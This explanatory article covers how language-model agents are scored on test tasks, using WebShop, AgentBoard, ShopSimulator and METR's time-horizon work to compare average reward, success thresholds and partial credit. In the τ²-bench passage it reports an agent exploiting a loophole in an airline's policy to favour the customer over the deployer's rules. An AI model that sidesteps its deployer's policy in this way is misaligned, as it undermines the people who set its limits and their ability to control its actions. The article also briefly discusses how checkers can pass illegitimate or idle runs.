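# How language-model agents are scored on test tasks: average reward, success rates and whether they measure real success

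## What a test of an agent records

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as answer questions. It takes an action, such as a web search, a click or a terminal command, reads the result and chooses the next action, and it repeats this until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and carry out tasks online. To find out how good an agent is, researchers give it a set of tasks and score each attempt. They usually publish the average score or the share of attempts that passed.

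Agents are harder to score than the models inside them. A multiple-choice exam comes with an answer key, but an agent produces an edited file, a changed database or a purchase, and someone has to decide beforehand how a machine will check whether the result is good. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

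### One episode in a simulated shop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is among the simplest realistic agent tasks. The agent shops in an online store built for the test, with 1.18 million products taken from amazon.com, and always has to buy something that meets a written request. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

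The agent starts at a search page that shows the request. There it can type a query, which brings up a list of products. On any other page it can only press buttons. Pressing a title opens that product's page, where the agent can pick a colour or size, read the description, or go back and search again. When it presses "Buy", the run ends and the store computes a number between 0 and 1.

Another request was for white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66, that are easy to install. A human shopper searched with the measurements spelled out, opened a product, went back, shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, chose the size, chose the white blackout version and bought it. This run took eight actions and earned a reward of 1.0. An agent that Yao and colleagues had trained searched, opened a product and pressed "Buy" without choosing a size or colour. Its run took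 three actions and earned 0.2.

Each of these runs is an *episode*, meaning one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the end. The number at the end is the *reward*, and whatever assigns it is the *checker*. In this store, the checker is a short program that uses labels hidden from the agent. Every product and every request has these labels. For the sneakers, the request's labels are "waterproof" and "soft sole", plus the colour option and the price ceiling. The program compares them with the product in the basket, and the reward is roughly the share of requirements that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is entirely the wrong type. As Yao and colleagues note, many items might satisfy a request for a red shirt, and any of them can earn full marks.

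A paid crowd worker looked at a product in the catalogue, with its labels, and wrote a request that would lead to it. Nobody actually wanted the sneakers. Whether an episode really succeeded therefore depends on what a person making that request would have accepted, but the store has no record of that, only the product labels.

### The agent, its scaffold and the paper trail

A *test suite*, or benchmark, is a collection of such tasks together with the environment they run in and the checkers that score them. The other terms vary. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial" and a checker a "grader", while other authors call a checker a "verifier", "evaluator" or "oracle". Mohammadi and colleagues found the share of successful attempts called "success rate", "task success rate" and "overall success rate", alongside the closely related terms "pass rate" and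 "task goal completion". NIST, the US standards agency, is still asking which terms the field should standardize. Its January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

The most confusing term is "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word from horse tack to software testing, where a test harness is the equipment that runs a piece of code and observes it, and then to the "evaluation harness", which feeds tasks to an agent and collects the scores. People also use "harness" for the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, but that software is part of the agent being tested, and *scaffold* is a clearer name for it.

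An agent test scores a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, so the scaffold needs its own name. A restrictive scaffold can lower a capable model's score, a risk that *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also raises. To separate the two effects, *PLE* (2026), which is a suite of 85 engineering tasks, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in seven different scaffolds. Most published scores come with no such comparison, so "Model X scores 70%" means only that the model scored 70% in the scaffold the testers chose.

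Besides the reward, an episode produces a final state of the environment and a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote, did and saw. The transcript may not match the final state. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

Many checkers score only what the agent left behind, not the transcript. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), checkers score the final files and application state, and researchers keep the transcripts for studying behaviour and resource use. Anthropic also recommends grading the result rather than the path, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. That seems right, but a checker that uses only the end state cannot tell a clever route from an illegitimate one unless the illegitimate one left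 traces in that state.

### Kinds of checker

Most checkers belong to one of these families, or combine several:

- Text matching compares the agent's answer with a stored one, either in full or by looking for the stored phrase somewhere inside it.
- State comparison looks at what the agent changed, such as the bookings in an airline's database, and compares it with the state that a correct run would leave.
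- Software tests run the code that the agent wrote and check that it behaves as it should.
- A model acting as judge reads the result, usually with a list of written criteria, and gives a verdict.
- Human graders do the same by hand, which is slow and expensive, and their verdicts are the standard against which developers calibrate the model judges.

WebShop's scoring program mostly checks the final state, meaning which product the agent chose, with which options and at what price. It also uses some text matching to detect the wrong type of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. When Yao and colleagues ran their agents on the real Amazon and eBay sites, they scored the episodes themselves, by hand, with the same formula.

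Checking programs are cheap, fast and repeatable, but they can wrongly reject a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A model judge handles varied answers better, but it may give different verdicts on the same work. The choice often depends on whether anyone can write the program at all. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, explains that dedicated checkers become hard to write once correctness depends on content, presentation or the inner state of an application. The developers therefore use an agent as the judge. After the run ends, it can use a command line and a browser to look for evidence in the workspace. If the task was to export a document as a PDF, the judge confirms that the file exists, then opens it and compares its contents with the source.

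When a task has several checkers, the designer must also decide how to combine their results. The designer can require every checker to pass, require their weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two rules.

### Reward, recorded success and genuine success

Suppose an agent told to buy the sneakers chooses a waterproof, soft-soled pair for 80 dollars, but in the wrong color, plain black. It has met three of the four requirements, so the reward is 0.75. The test records a success if the reward is at or above the *success threshold*. WebShop sets this threshold at 1, so the purchase is a failure. With a threshold of 0.7, it would count as a success despite the wrong color.

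*Recorded success* therefore means that the reward reached a threshold that somebody chose. *Genuine success* means that the agent did the task as the person who set it intended, whatever the checker reports. In the plain-black case, the checker's result matches the customer's judgement that the colour is wrong. The two can differ because WebShop's labels come from phrases that its builders extracted from product titles and descriptions. If a seller calls a leaky shoe waterproof, an agent that buys it can earn full marks, which is a *false pass*. If a shoe has soft soles but its listing never produced the label "soft sole", the agent loses credit for a purchase that the customer would have liked, and the test records a *false fail*.

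*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) builds a test suite around the difference between genuine success and obeying the instruction to the letter. Each task has a fixed list of true requirements. The agent could discover all of them from the code, the records or experiments in its workspace, but the simulated user who gives the instruction may know only some of them. A private checker then tests the work against the true list, so an agent that does everything the user asked for can still fail.

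It is sometimes unclear whose intention should count. On a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a suite of simulated customer-service tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result, but the checker marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic regards the solution as better for the customer, and it probably was. An airline that had deployed the agent to apply its policy might disagree, so calling the result a false fail assumes that the customer set the task rather than the airline.

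### From ability to score

People rarely care about sneakers in a simulated shop. They want to know whether the agent can follow instructions on the web, and the score is supposed to be evidence of that. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, who went on to audit ten popular agent tests, set out the reasoning as a chain:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent does the task ⇔ the checker reports success

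*Task validity*, the link on the left, means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity*, the link on the right, means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Each link has to hold in both directions, so a test can go wrong in four ways.

A test lacks task validity if an agent can do the task without the ability being tested, or has the ability but can't use it. WebShop describes a deliberately simple program that pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result. When that result is the right product, the program has done the task without understanding the request. Conversely, an agent with the ability may be unable to use it because a website in the test blocks it after too many requests. A test lacks outcome validity if it passes an agent that failed the task or fails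 one that succeeded.

Which of these problems matters depends on how the reader will use the score. Someone who only needs the work done can accept shortcuts that will also be available on the real job, but not false passes. Someone who wants to predict how the agent will do on other tasks has to worry about both. A low score is evidence of inability only if the tasks were possible and the checker accepted good work. A common precaution is to store a reference solution for each task and confirm that it passes. This shows that the task can be solved and that the checker accepts at least one right answer, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts or false passes.

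Task validity and outcome validity can be hard to separate in practice. In some tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, a customer demands a change that the rules forbid, such as altering a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the checker tests whether the database is unchanged, and an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues use this case to illustrate broken task validity, and later list it under failed checks for outcome validity. Both classifications are defensible. If the task is to leave the booking unchanged, the idle agent completed it without any ability, which is a problem of task validity. If the task is to recognise that the request is forbidden and refuse it, the idle agent failed and the checker was wrong to pass it, which is a problem of outcome validity. The classification depends on how the task is defined, and test designers do not always write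 that down.

The "if and only if" is also an idealisation, because language models vary from run to run. An agent that can do a task may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so a single episode is weak evidence of its ability even when the task and the checker are both perfect.

### Where the average came from

Averaging rewards is older than language-model agents. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a neural network to play Atari video games and measured it by the total reward it collected in a game, averaged over a number of games. The reward was the change in the game's own score, so it arrived throughout play. The goal was to score points, so the evaluation needed no success threshold. WebShop also averages rewards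 but gives only one, at the end of each episode. A middling number is harder to interpret there than in a video game, where half the points still count, because a half-correct purchase may be useless.

The reward used to train an agent can differ from the one used to test it, even in the same environment, so a "reward" in a training curve and a "reward" in a results table may be different quantities. Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training, to keep the scale steady across games, and then evaluated on the unmodified games. The Atari experiments in *ANO* (2026) still do this. The difference is larger in WebShop. The training runs in *BLPO* (2026) give 10 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, and subtract 0.1 whenever the model's output breaks the required format. The evaluation then reports WebShop's usual two measures,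 the average with partial credit and the success rate, as does *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). An agent that buys the plain black sneakers therefore gets 0 for success in training but 0.75 in the test average.

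## Average reward and partial credit

To compute an average reward, testers add up the rewards of all the episodes and divide by the number of episodes, N:

average reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

An agent that earns rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 in four episodes has an average reward of 0.5. WebShop multiplies this average by 100 and calls the result the "task score", so the agent would score 50. Its success rate would be 25%, because only one of the four episodes earned the full reward of 1.

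When success means a reward of 1, as it does in WebShop, the two measures differ only by the credit that failures earn:

average reward = success rate + (1 − success rate) × average reward of the failures

In the example, that is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.5. The average can't be lower than the success rate, but it can be far higher. If every task has four equally weighted requirements, a failed attempt can earn at most 0.75. An average of 0.62 is then possible with any success rate from 0 to 62%, and an average of 0.89 is possible with any success rate from 56% to 89%.

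### WebShop's reward, term by term

Each WebShop request describes one particular product, the target, though others can earn full marks too. The store computes:

reward = type factor × (attributes met + options met + price point) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The attributes are the hidden labels, and the options are choices such as colour and size. The price point is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The "+ 1" in the denominator accounts for this point.

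For example, a request that specifies two attributes, one option and a price limit has four requirements. If an agent buys a product of the right type within the price limit, but the product has only one of the attributes and the agent chose the wrong option, the purchase meets two of the four requirements and the reward is 2/4 = 0.5.

The type factor lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of thing. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language shop modelled on WebShop, reuses and explains this factor. It equals 1 if the purchase and the target share the same initial search query, have at least two levels of their category paths in common, or overlap in more than a fifth of their title keywords. Otherwise it is 0.5, falling to 0.1 if the titles are barely similar and to 0 if they have nothing in common. With these lower factors, the purchase worth 0.5 would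 score 0.25, 0.05 or 0. One human shopper, looking for a lead-free birthday-cake jar candle, settled for the first candle they opened and scored 0.03, which is about what the formula gives for meeting one requirement out of three with a type factor of 0.1.

Passing one test out of three is easy. In every row of the training results that Wang and colleagues publish for their own shop, the category score equals the share of runs that ended in a purchase. Every purchase therefore got the full type factor, so the factor made no difference to the scores.

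### Why a crude rule earned 45.6

In 2022, Yao and colleagues tested people and programs on 500 shopping requests. Human experts had an average score of 82.1 and earned full marks on 59.6% of the requests. The best trained agent averaged 62.4, with full marks on 28.7%. A program that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result averaged 45.6, with full marks on 9.6%.

The crude rule's average score was more than half that of a human expert, but its success rate was about a sixth of the expert's. Nearly four-fifths of the rule's score came from purchases that failed.

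The rule earned so much because most of the store's requirements are easy to meet by accident. The search engine matches words in product titles and descriptions, and the builders extracted the attributes from that same text. A worker who could see those attributes then wrote the request, so pasting it into the search box tends to bring up products with the right labels. The rule scored 66.6 out of 100 on attributes and 80.5 on type. The price limit is always above the target's price, so similar products often meet it too. The rule never chooses an option, so it gets no points for options.

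Yao and colleagues also measured how much better a shopper could do with the same search. They wrote a program that had access to the hidden reward, tried every product in the results with every combination of options, and bought the best. With the pasted request as its search query, the program earned full marks 85.4% of the time and averaged 94.9. So the results usually included a fully satisfactory product, but the rule had bought the wrong one or left the options unset.

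People can shop this way too. The lowest-scoring human worker averaged 45.8 and earned full marks on 10% of tasks, almost exactly the rule's result. Yao and colleagues attribute such failures to impatience, where the worker searches once and picks the first item that looks relevant.

The same average can also come with very different success rates. When Yao and colleagues ran the rule on the real Amazon site for 100 requests, it averaged 45.8 again but earned full marks on 19% of them. After they trained their agent further by trial and error, its average rose from 59.9 to 62.4 while its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent had learned to explore less and buy sooner, which improved its scores for attributes, type and price but cut its option score from 45.2 to 38.9.

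### The same test in 2026

Agents now do much better. Li and colleagues report an average of 88.8 and a success rate of 79.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, report 89.4 and 82.8% for a model of the same size that they trained with an earlier method, SDAR. Both models score above the human experts of 2022, though Zhang and colleagues test under different conditions, with 128 requests instead of 500 and at most 15 turns. Both models are also small and were trained on WebShop itself, so the results do not show what the strongest general models would score.

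The last column below follows from the other two by the equation given earlier.

| Shopper | Average reward × 100 | Success rate | Average reward of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, 2022 | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |
| Best trained agent, 2022 | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| First-result rule, 2022 | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained, 2026 | 46.5 | 4.7% | 0.44 |
| 7B model, Li and colleagues, 2026 | 88.8 | 79.7% | 0.45 |
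| 7B model with SDAR, 2026 | 89.4 | 82.8% | 0.38 |

The success rates range from 5% to 83%, but WebShop gives failed purchases roughly the same average credit in every row, a little under half a mark. The average reward therefore mostly follows the success rate over a narrower range, and it inflates the scores of weak agents most. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B model averages slightly more than the crude rule, even though it succeeds half as often.

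This holds only for agents that buy something, since a run that ends without a purchase earns 0. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model in the same comparison averaged 5.9 and earned full marks on 1.6% of runs. It scored 40 points lower than a rule that requires no understanding, probably because most of its runs never reached the "Buy" button.

One row in Zhang and colleagues' table cannot be right. It lists an average of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.8% for an untrained model, but a single success in 128 requests would alone raise the average to 0.8.

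### Scoring the purchases again by hand

To check their formula against human judgement, Yao and colleagues rescored by hand the purchases from 100 runs by average crowd workers and 100 by expert workers. They compared the results with the original rewards only after they had finished. They kept the formula but accepted synonyms, so a purchase got the point if the request asked for something lightweight and the listing had only "easy carry". It did not get the point if the shopper chose blue when the request asked for cyan and cyan was available.

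The automatic reward was too strict. Scoring the purchases by hand raised the average workers' score from 74.9 to 76.3 and the experts' from 81.5 to 89.9. The experts' score for attributes alone rose from 78.1 to 88.2. The hand and automatic scores correlated at 0.86 for average workers and 0.77 for experts, and no purchase scored lower by hand than automatically. Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on real performance.

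The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. Their one change to the formula could only add points, so the hand scores had to be at least as high. The graders also relied on the product listing, so a leaky shoe listed as waterproof would still have received full marks. The hand scoring could therefore find false fails but not false passes of this kind. Checkers in other tests produce both false fails and false passes.

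Strict checking lowered the experts' results by 8.4 points and the average workers' by 1.4. All 200 runs were by people, and there is no corresponding figure for agents. The human scores don't reflect ordinary shopping either, because the workers' instructions coached them on satisfying the checker, telling them to disregard the product photo when deciding on a match and to look for options that appeared almost word for word.

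Strict matching should also lower the success rate more than the average reward. If the program misses one synonym in a request with four requirements, an otherwise successful episode loses only a quarter of a mark in the average but counts as a failure in the success rate. The hand scoring covers only the average.

### Credit for getting part of the way

WebShop scores only the final purchase. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead gives partial credit for stages of a task. It uses a *progress rate* between 0 and 1 to score all nine kinds of task in its suite, which include household chores in a text world, games, websites and office tools.

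For most tasks, the developers split the goal into subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave. With four subgoals, opening the fridge moves the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. Where the state can be compared directly with the goal, as with the cells of a spreadsheet, a similarity score replaces the count of subgoals. In both cases:

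progress rate = the highest match with the goal reached at any point so far

Because the formula takes the highest value, an agent that gets halfway and then undoes its work still receives half credit. The score therefore makes sense as a measure of how far the agent got, rather than of the state it left at the end.

The progress rate depends on subgoals that people have to choose. Ma and colleagues replaced the ones that came with ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, because they were sparse and unevenly weighted. They also edited about 5% of the problems so that each had only one possible sequence of subgoals. To check the result, four of the authors rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks on a scale from 0% to 100%, without seeing the automatic score. Their average rating had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task. This is good evidence that the progress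 rate measures what these raters regarded as progress, but it doesn't show that anyone would want a half-finished task.

The argument for the progress rate is that it can tell weak agents apart. Averaged over the nine tasks, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of only 2.1% and 3.9%, but progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. On WebShop, one of the nine tasks, the success rate separates the models more clearly, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the progress rate is more discriminating in general. In their WebShop figures, 18 of the 19 models have progress rates between 63.5% and 76.5%, while their success rates range from 10.8% to 39.0%. Claude 2 and Lemur-70b differ by less than three points in progress rate but by 26 points in success rate. Partial credit seems to help most when hardly any agent can finish the task, and to blur the differences between agents when some can finish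 it and failed attempts still earn much of the credit.

### Adding or multiplying

ShopSimulator scores the same purchases in two ways. Its additive reward is WebShop's formula. Its multiplicative reward takes the share of attributes met, the share of options met and the price point, and multiplies them together with the type factor. For a request with two attributes, one option and a price limit, and a product of the right type, the two compare as follows:

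| Purchase | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 1 | 1 |
| Lacks one attribute | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wrong option | 0.75 | 0 |
| Too expensive | 0.75 | 0 |
| Lacks one attribute, wrong option | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores for attributes, options and price prevents a low price from making up for a wrong size. But it also makes the penalty for missing a requirement depend on how many requirements of that kind there are. Missing the only option reduces the total score to zero, while missing one of two attributes halves it.

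The choice changes the picture a good deal. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, in four kinds of shopping task. Its overall average was 59.5 with the additive reward and 36.6 with the multiplicative one, and it earned full marks 32.7% of the time. For nearly all of the 14 models, the multiplicative average lies only a few points above the success rate, so it adds little to it. (For Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of the four settings it lies below, at 23.8 against 29.1%, which is impossible if both figures are right.)

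An additive average can also rise for reasons that have little to do with shopping well. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B finished 61% of the simplest tasks by recommending a product. After training on examples of successful runs, it finished 95%, and its additive average rose from 38.9 to 62.7. Divided by the share of finished runs, the average rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, so almost all of the gain came from finishing more often. The success rate among finished runs rose from 23% to 34%, but this improvement barely shows in the additive average.

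### Training on full marks, testing on both

Partial credit can give an agent more to learn from, but it also reinforces answers that don't fully meet the request. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward of 1 or 0 makes it hard for an agent to learn in stages, because it gets nothing for meeting only some of the requirements. In a widely used training method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others in the group. If every attempt scores 0, there is nothing to reinforce. With partial credit, the attempts might score 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent could learn from the difference. However, it would learn to treat a partial match as a decent answer, such as black sneakers when the request was for black-and-blue ones.

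Recent work mostly trains agents without partial credit, even though this makes learning harder. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give a reward of 10 for full marks and 0 for anything less, and they compute the partial-credit score only to report it. When every attempt in a group fails, Li and colleagues let a second, frozen model take over partway through one of the failed runs. If it rescues the run, the agent learns from the rescue and practises finishing the task itself. Their agents average almost 89 on the partial-credit score despite never receiving partial credit in training, because full marks count towards that score too.

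Neither paper trains the same agent with partial credit for comparison. ShopSimulator comes closest. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once on the additive reward and once on the multiplicative one, in each of the four settings:

| Setting | Success rate, additive training | Success rate, multiplicative training |
|---|---|---|
| Full request given at the start | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Agent has to question the shopper | 18.6% | 22.3% |
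| Part of the request given at the start, the rest in a shopper profile | 33.0% | 38.4% |
| Questions plus a shopper profile | 28.4% | 28.3% |

Wang and colleagues describe the multiplicative reward as consistently better, but it clearly improved success in only three of the four settings and made little difference in the fourth. More surprisingly, training on the multiplicative reward also produced the higher *additive* average in all four, so even someone who cared only about partial credit would have done better to train on the stricter reward. They suggest that the multiplicative reward pushes the agent to work on whichever requirement it meets least often, instead of collecting easy points.

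### What breaks an average

Usually no one has carefully chosen the weights in a partial-credit formula. WebShop gives every requirement the same weight, so a mistake lowers the reward more when the request lists fewer requirements. Missing an attribute loses half the reward if the request names one attribute and a price, but an eighth if it names five attributes, two options and a price. Yao and colleagues say that one could weight the parts differently. Different weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a request names two attributes, one option and a price limit. An agent that misses only the option earns 0.75, and so does an agent that misses only one attribute. If the option counts double, the first earns 0.6 and the second 0.8. If the option is a shoe size, the customer would probably prefer that it count double.

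Averaging partial credit makes sense to the extent that the parts of a task are useful on their own. When meeting one requirement cannot make up for missing another, no weighting helps. For example, an agent might book a flight for the right passenger, on the right day and within the budget, but to the wrong city. With equal weights, it meets three of four requirements and scores 0.75, so four such bookings count as much as three correct ones, although a traveller would prefer the three correct ones. But if the task is to correct ten separate errors in a document, fixing seven is most of the job, and partial credit describes the result better than marking it as a failure.

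Penalties for individual steps make a score depend on how the agent reached the outcome as well as on the outcome itself. In training, Li and colleagues subtract 0.1 for every badly formatted action, which is small next to the 10 points for a success, and they leave this penalty out of both published measures. On WebShop's scale from 0 to 1, the same penalty would reduce the score for a perfect purchase after ten malformed actions to 0, the same as for doing nothing. An agent that made a few formatting errors and ran out of turns before buying anything would score below one that gave up at once. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also uses a strict format penalty in training.

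Averages over several tasks can also mislead when the tasks use different scales. In the training set-up of Zhang and colleagues, a success is worth 10 in household chores and in WebShop but only 1 in a question-answering task. If one agent succeeds at 90% of the chores and 40% of the questions, and another succeeds at 80% of both, averaging the raw rewards gives the first agent 4.7 and the second 4.4. Dividing each reward by its maximum before averaging gives 0.65 and 0.80, which puts the second agent ahead. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each task separately, as a percentage.

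Dividing by the maximum is impossible when a score has no upper limit, as in many video games. A game of Pong ends at 21 points while other Atari games run into the thousands, so a plain average over games would mostly reflect the games with the largest numbers. The usual remedy is to rescale each score between two reference points:

normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

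The baseline is often an agent that acts at random, and the reference is often a human. Normalising also helps with bounded scores. In the 2022 WebShop results, the best agent's average was 76% of the experts', but with the crude rule as the baseline, it had covered only 46% of the distance to the experts. Normalising does not cap scores, so an agent that scores 50 times the human reference in one game and nothing in nine others still averages five times the human level. For this reason, testers may cap the scores or report the median over games.

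Even when every score is on the same scale, an average depends on how much each task counts. Zhang and colleagues combine seven question-answering datasets and, according to their formula, weight them equally regardless of size. For a model with 3 billion parameters, they report an average of 45.0 for their own method and 44.6 for the best rival. But the seven scores listed for their method average 44.1, so the rival is ahead by the stated formula.

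## How the success threshold is chosen

WebShop counts only full marks as a success, but its designers could have put the threshold anywhere. If c is the threshold, the success rate at c is the share of the N episodes whose reward is at least c:

S(c) = (number of episodes with reward ≥ c) / N

When c is 0, every episode succeeds. As c rises, S(c) stays level or falls, and at c = 1 only episodes with full reward succeed. Some researchers instead define success as a reward *above* c, which matters when a test gives only a few different rewards. If a purchase has four equally weighted requirements and misses one, it succeeds under "at least 0.75" but fails under "above 0.75", which requires all four.

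### The average reward as an area

For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward is the area under the curve of S(c):

average reward = ∫₀¹ S(c) dc

To see why, take a single episode with a reward of 0.7. It is a success at every threshold up to 0.7 and a failure at every higher one, so its curve has height 1 from 0 to 0.7 and height 0 after that, and the area under it is 0.7. S(c) is the average of all the episodes' curves, so the area under it is the average of their rewards.

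The four episodes from the earlier example, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, illustrate this. Their success rate is 75% for thresholds up to 0.25, 50% for thresholds above 0.25 and up to 0.75, and 25% for thresholds above 0.75 and up to 1. The area is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the average reward.

An average reward equals the expected success rate when the threshold is chosen at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It gives a threshold of 0.1 as much weight as one of 0.9, although hardly anyone would accept a reward of 0.1 as success.

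Suppose agent A always earns 0.7, while agent B earns 1 half the time and 0.2 otherwise:

| Threshold | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.7 | 100% | 50% |
| Above 0.7, up to 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average reward | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At a success threshold of 0.5, agent A succeeds on 100% of tasks and agent B on 50%. If success requires full marks, B still succeeds on 50% and A on none. A has the higher average reward because it leads over a wider range of thresholds. B is probably the better agent for shopping, where a nearly right purchase may be useless, while A is probably better for correcting errors in a document.

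The choice of threshold can change which of two agents ranks higher only if their success-rate curves cross. If one agent's success rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold and higher at some, its average is also higher. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) points out that anyone can check for it by plotting both curves. When one agent dominates, the choice of threshold affects only the size of its lead.

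Dominance is rare in large test suites. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared programs that learn to play Atari games and found that their curves often cross several times. One program, IQN, did better than another, Rainbow, at thresholds of at least twice the human score, but worse at lower thresholds. In WebShop, further training raised the agent's average but lowered its success rate, so the new curve must also have been higher than the old one at some thresholds and lower at others.

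### Full marks

If success requires full marks, the designer does not have to decide how much of a task is enough, but the success rate depends heavily on the number of requirements. Suppose an agent meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all L of them is p^L. At p = 0.95, the agent earns full marks on 81% of tasks with four requirements, 36% of tasks with 20, and 8% of tasks with 50. With partial credit, its average score would be 0.95 in all three cases.

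If an agent meets each of a task's L requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p^L. Real requirements are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a request may miss several at once, in which case the success rate falls more slowly than p^L as L grows. Even so, success rates that require full marks aren't comparable between long and short tasks, and a low rate may only mean that the tasks have many requirements.

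Some tasks have no maximum score, so the success threshold has to be set another way. For example, if the task is to make a program run as fast as possible, an agent can always look for a faster version.

### A human standard

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) based the success threshold on human performance. Most of them work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. They needed to score every run on 170 tasks as a pass or a fail. Many of the tasks already had only those two outcomes, and the researchers converted the scores on the rest in two ways.

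HCAST is a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. For tasks that allow scores in between, a target score was set by hand. The human testers tried to reach this target, and Kwa and colleagues used it to decide which human and agent runs had succeeded.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended research tasks, such as speeding up a training script or repairing a damaged language model. The testers were told to get the best score they could in eight hours, with no set target. The threshold for each task is the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours.

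"Success" therefore has two meanings in the same results. An agent succeeds on an HCAST task if it does what somebody considered adequate, and on a RE-Bench task if it matches what an average expert achieved in a full day of work. Unless all the experts scored the same, some of them failed by the RE-Bench standard.

A human standard also depends on which humans set it and what help they had. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the RE-Bench testers could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold. In a separate experiment, they gave real issues from their own code repository to outside contractors and to its maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a threshold defined as "what a skilled person achieves in eight hours" could be very different for the two groups.

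Turning scores into passes and failures also hides progress below the threshold. Of the 14 models with published RE-Bench success rates, six never passed and another six passed at most 11% of the time. Some of those twelve may have come much closer to the human average than others, but this would barely show in their success rates.

Kwa and colleagues checked how much converting scores to pass or fail matters by repeating their main calculation with continuous scores. The calculation estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, has a time horizon of nearly two hours with continuous scores. That is close to o3's time horizon with pass-or-fail scoring (110 minutes), although o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4%. The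 comparison is rough because the check used a slightly different version of the data.

Kwa and colleagues think the continuous version overstates what recent models can do, because averaging 0.5 on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time. Agent A is an extreme case. If the human threshold were 0.8, it would never succeed, yet its average of 0.7 is well above 0.5. The continuous version probably also exaggerates the speed of progress, since longer tasks are more often scored continuously. But they think it gets more information out of RE-Bench. Under both versions, o3 is above the long-run trend.

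A threshold near the human average can also produce large jumps in the success rate. METR (2026) reports that success rates on four RE-Bench tasks rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for its successor, Opus 4.6. These tasks are public, and leaving out all the public tasks cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect and that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation. That may be right, but success rates alone don't show how far the scores moved, because a model that went from scoring just below the average expert to just above would produce the same jump.

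### A rank among human competitors

MLE-bench, a suite of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, sets its thresholds by rank. The checker scores the agent's submission, finds where that score would have ranked among the human entrants, and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal under rules based on Kaggle's own. The main result reported is often the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

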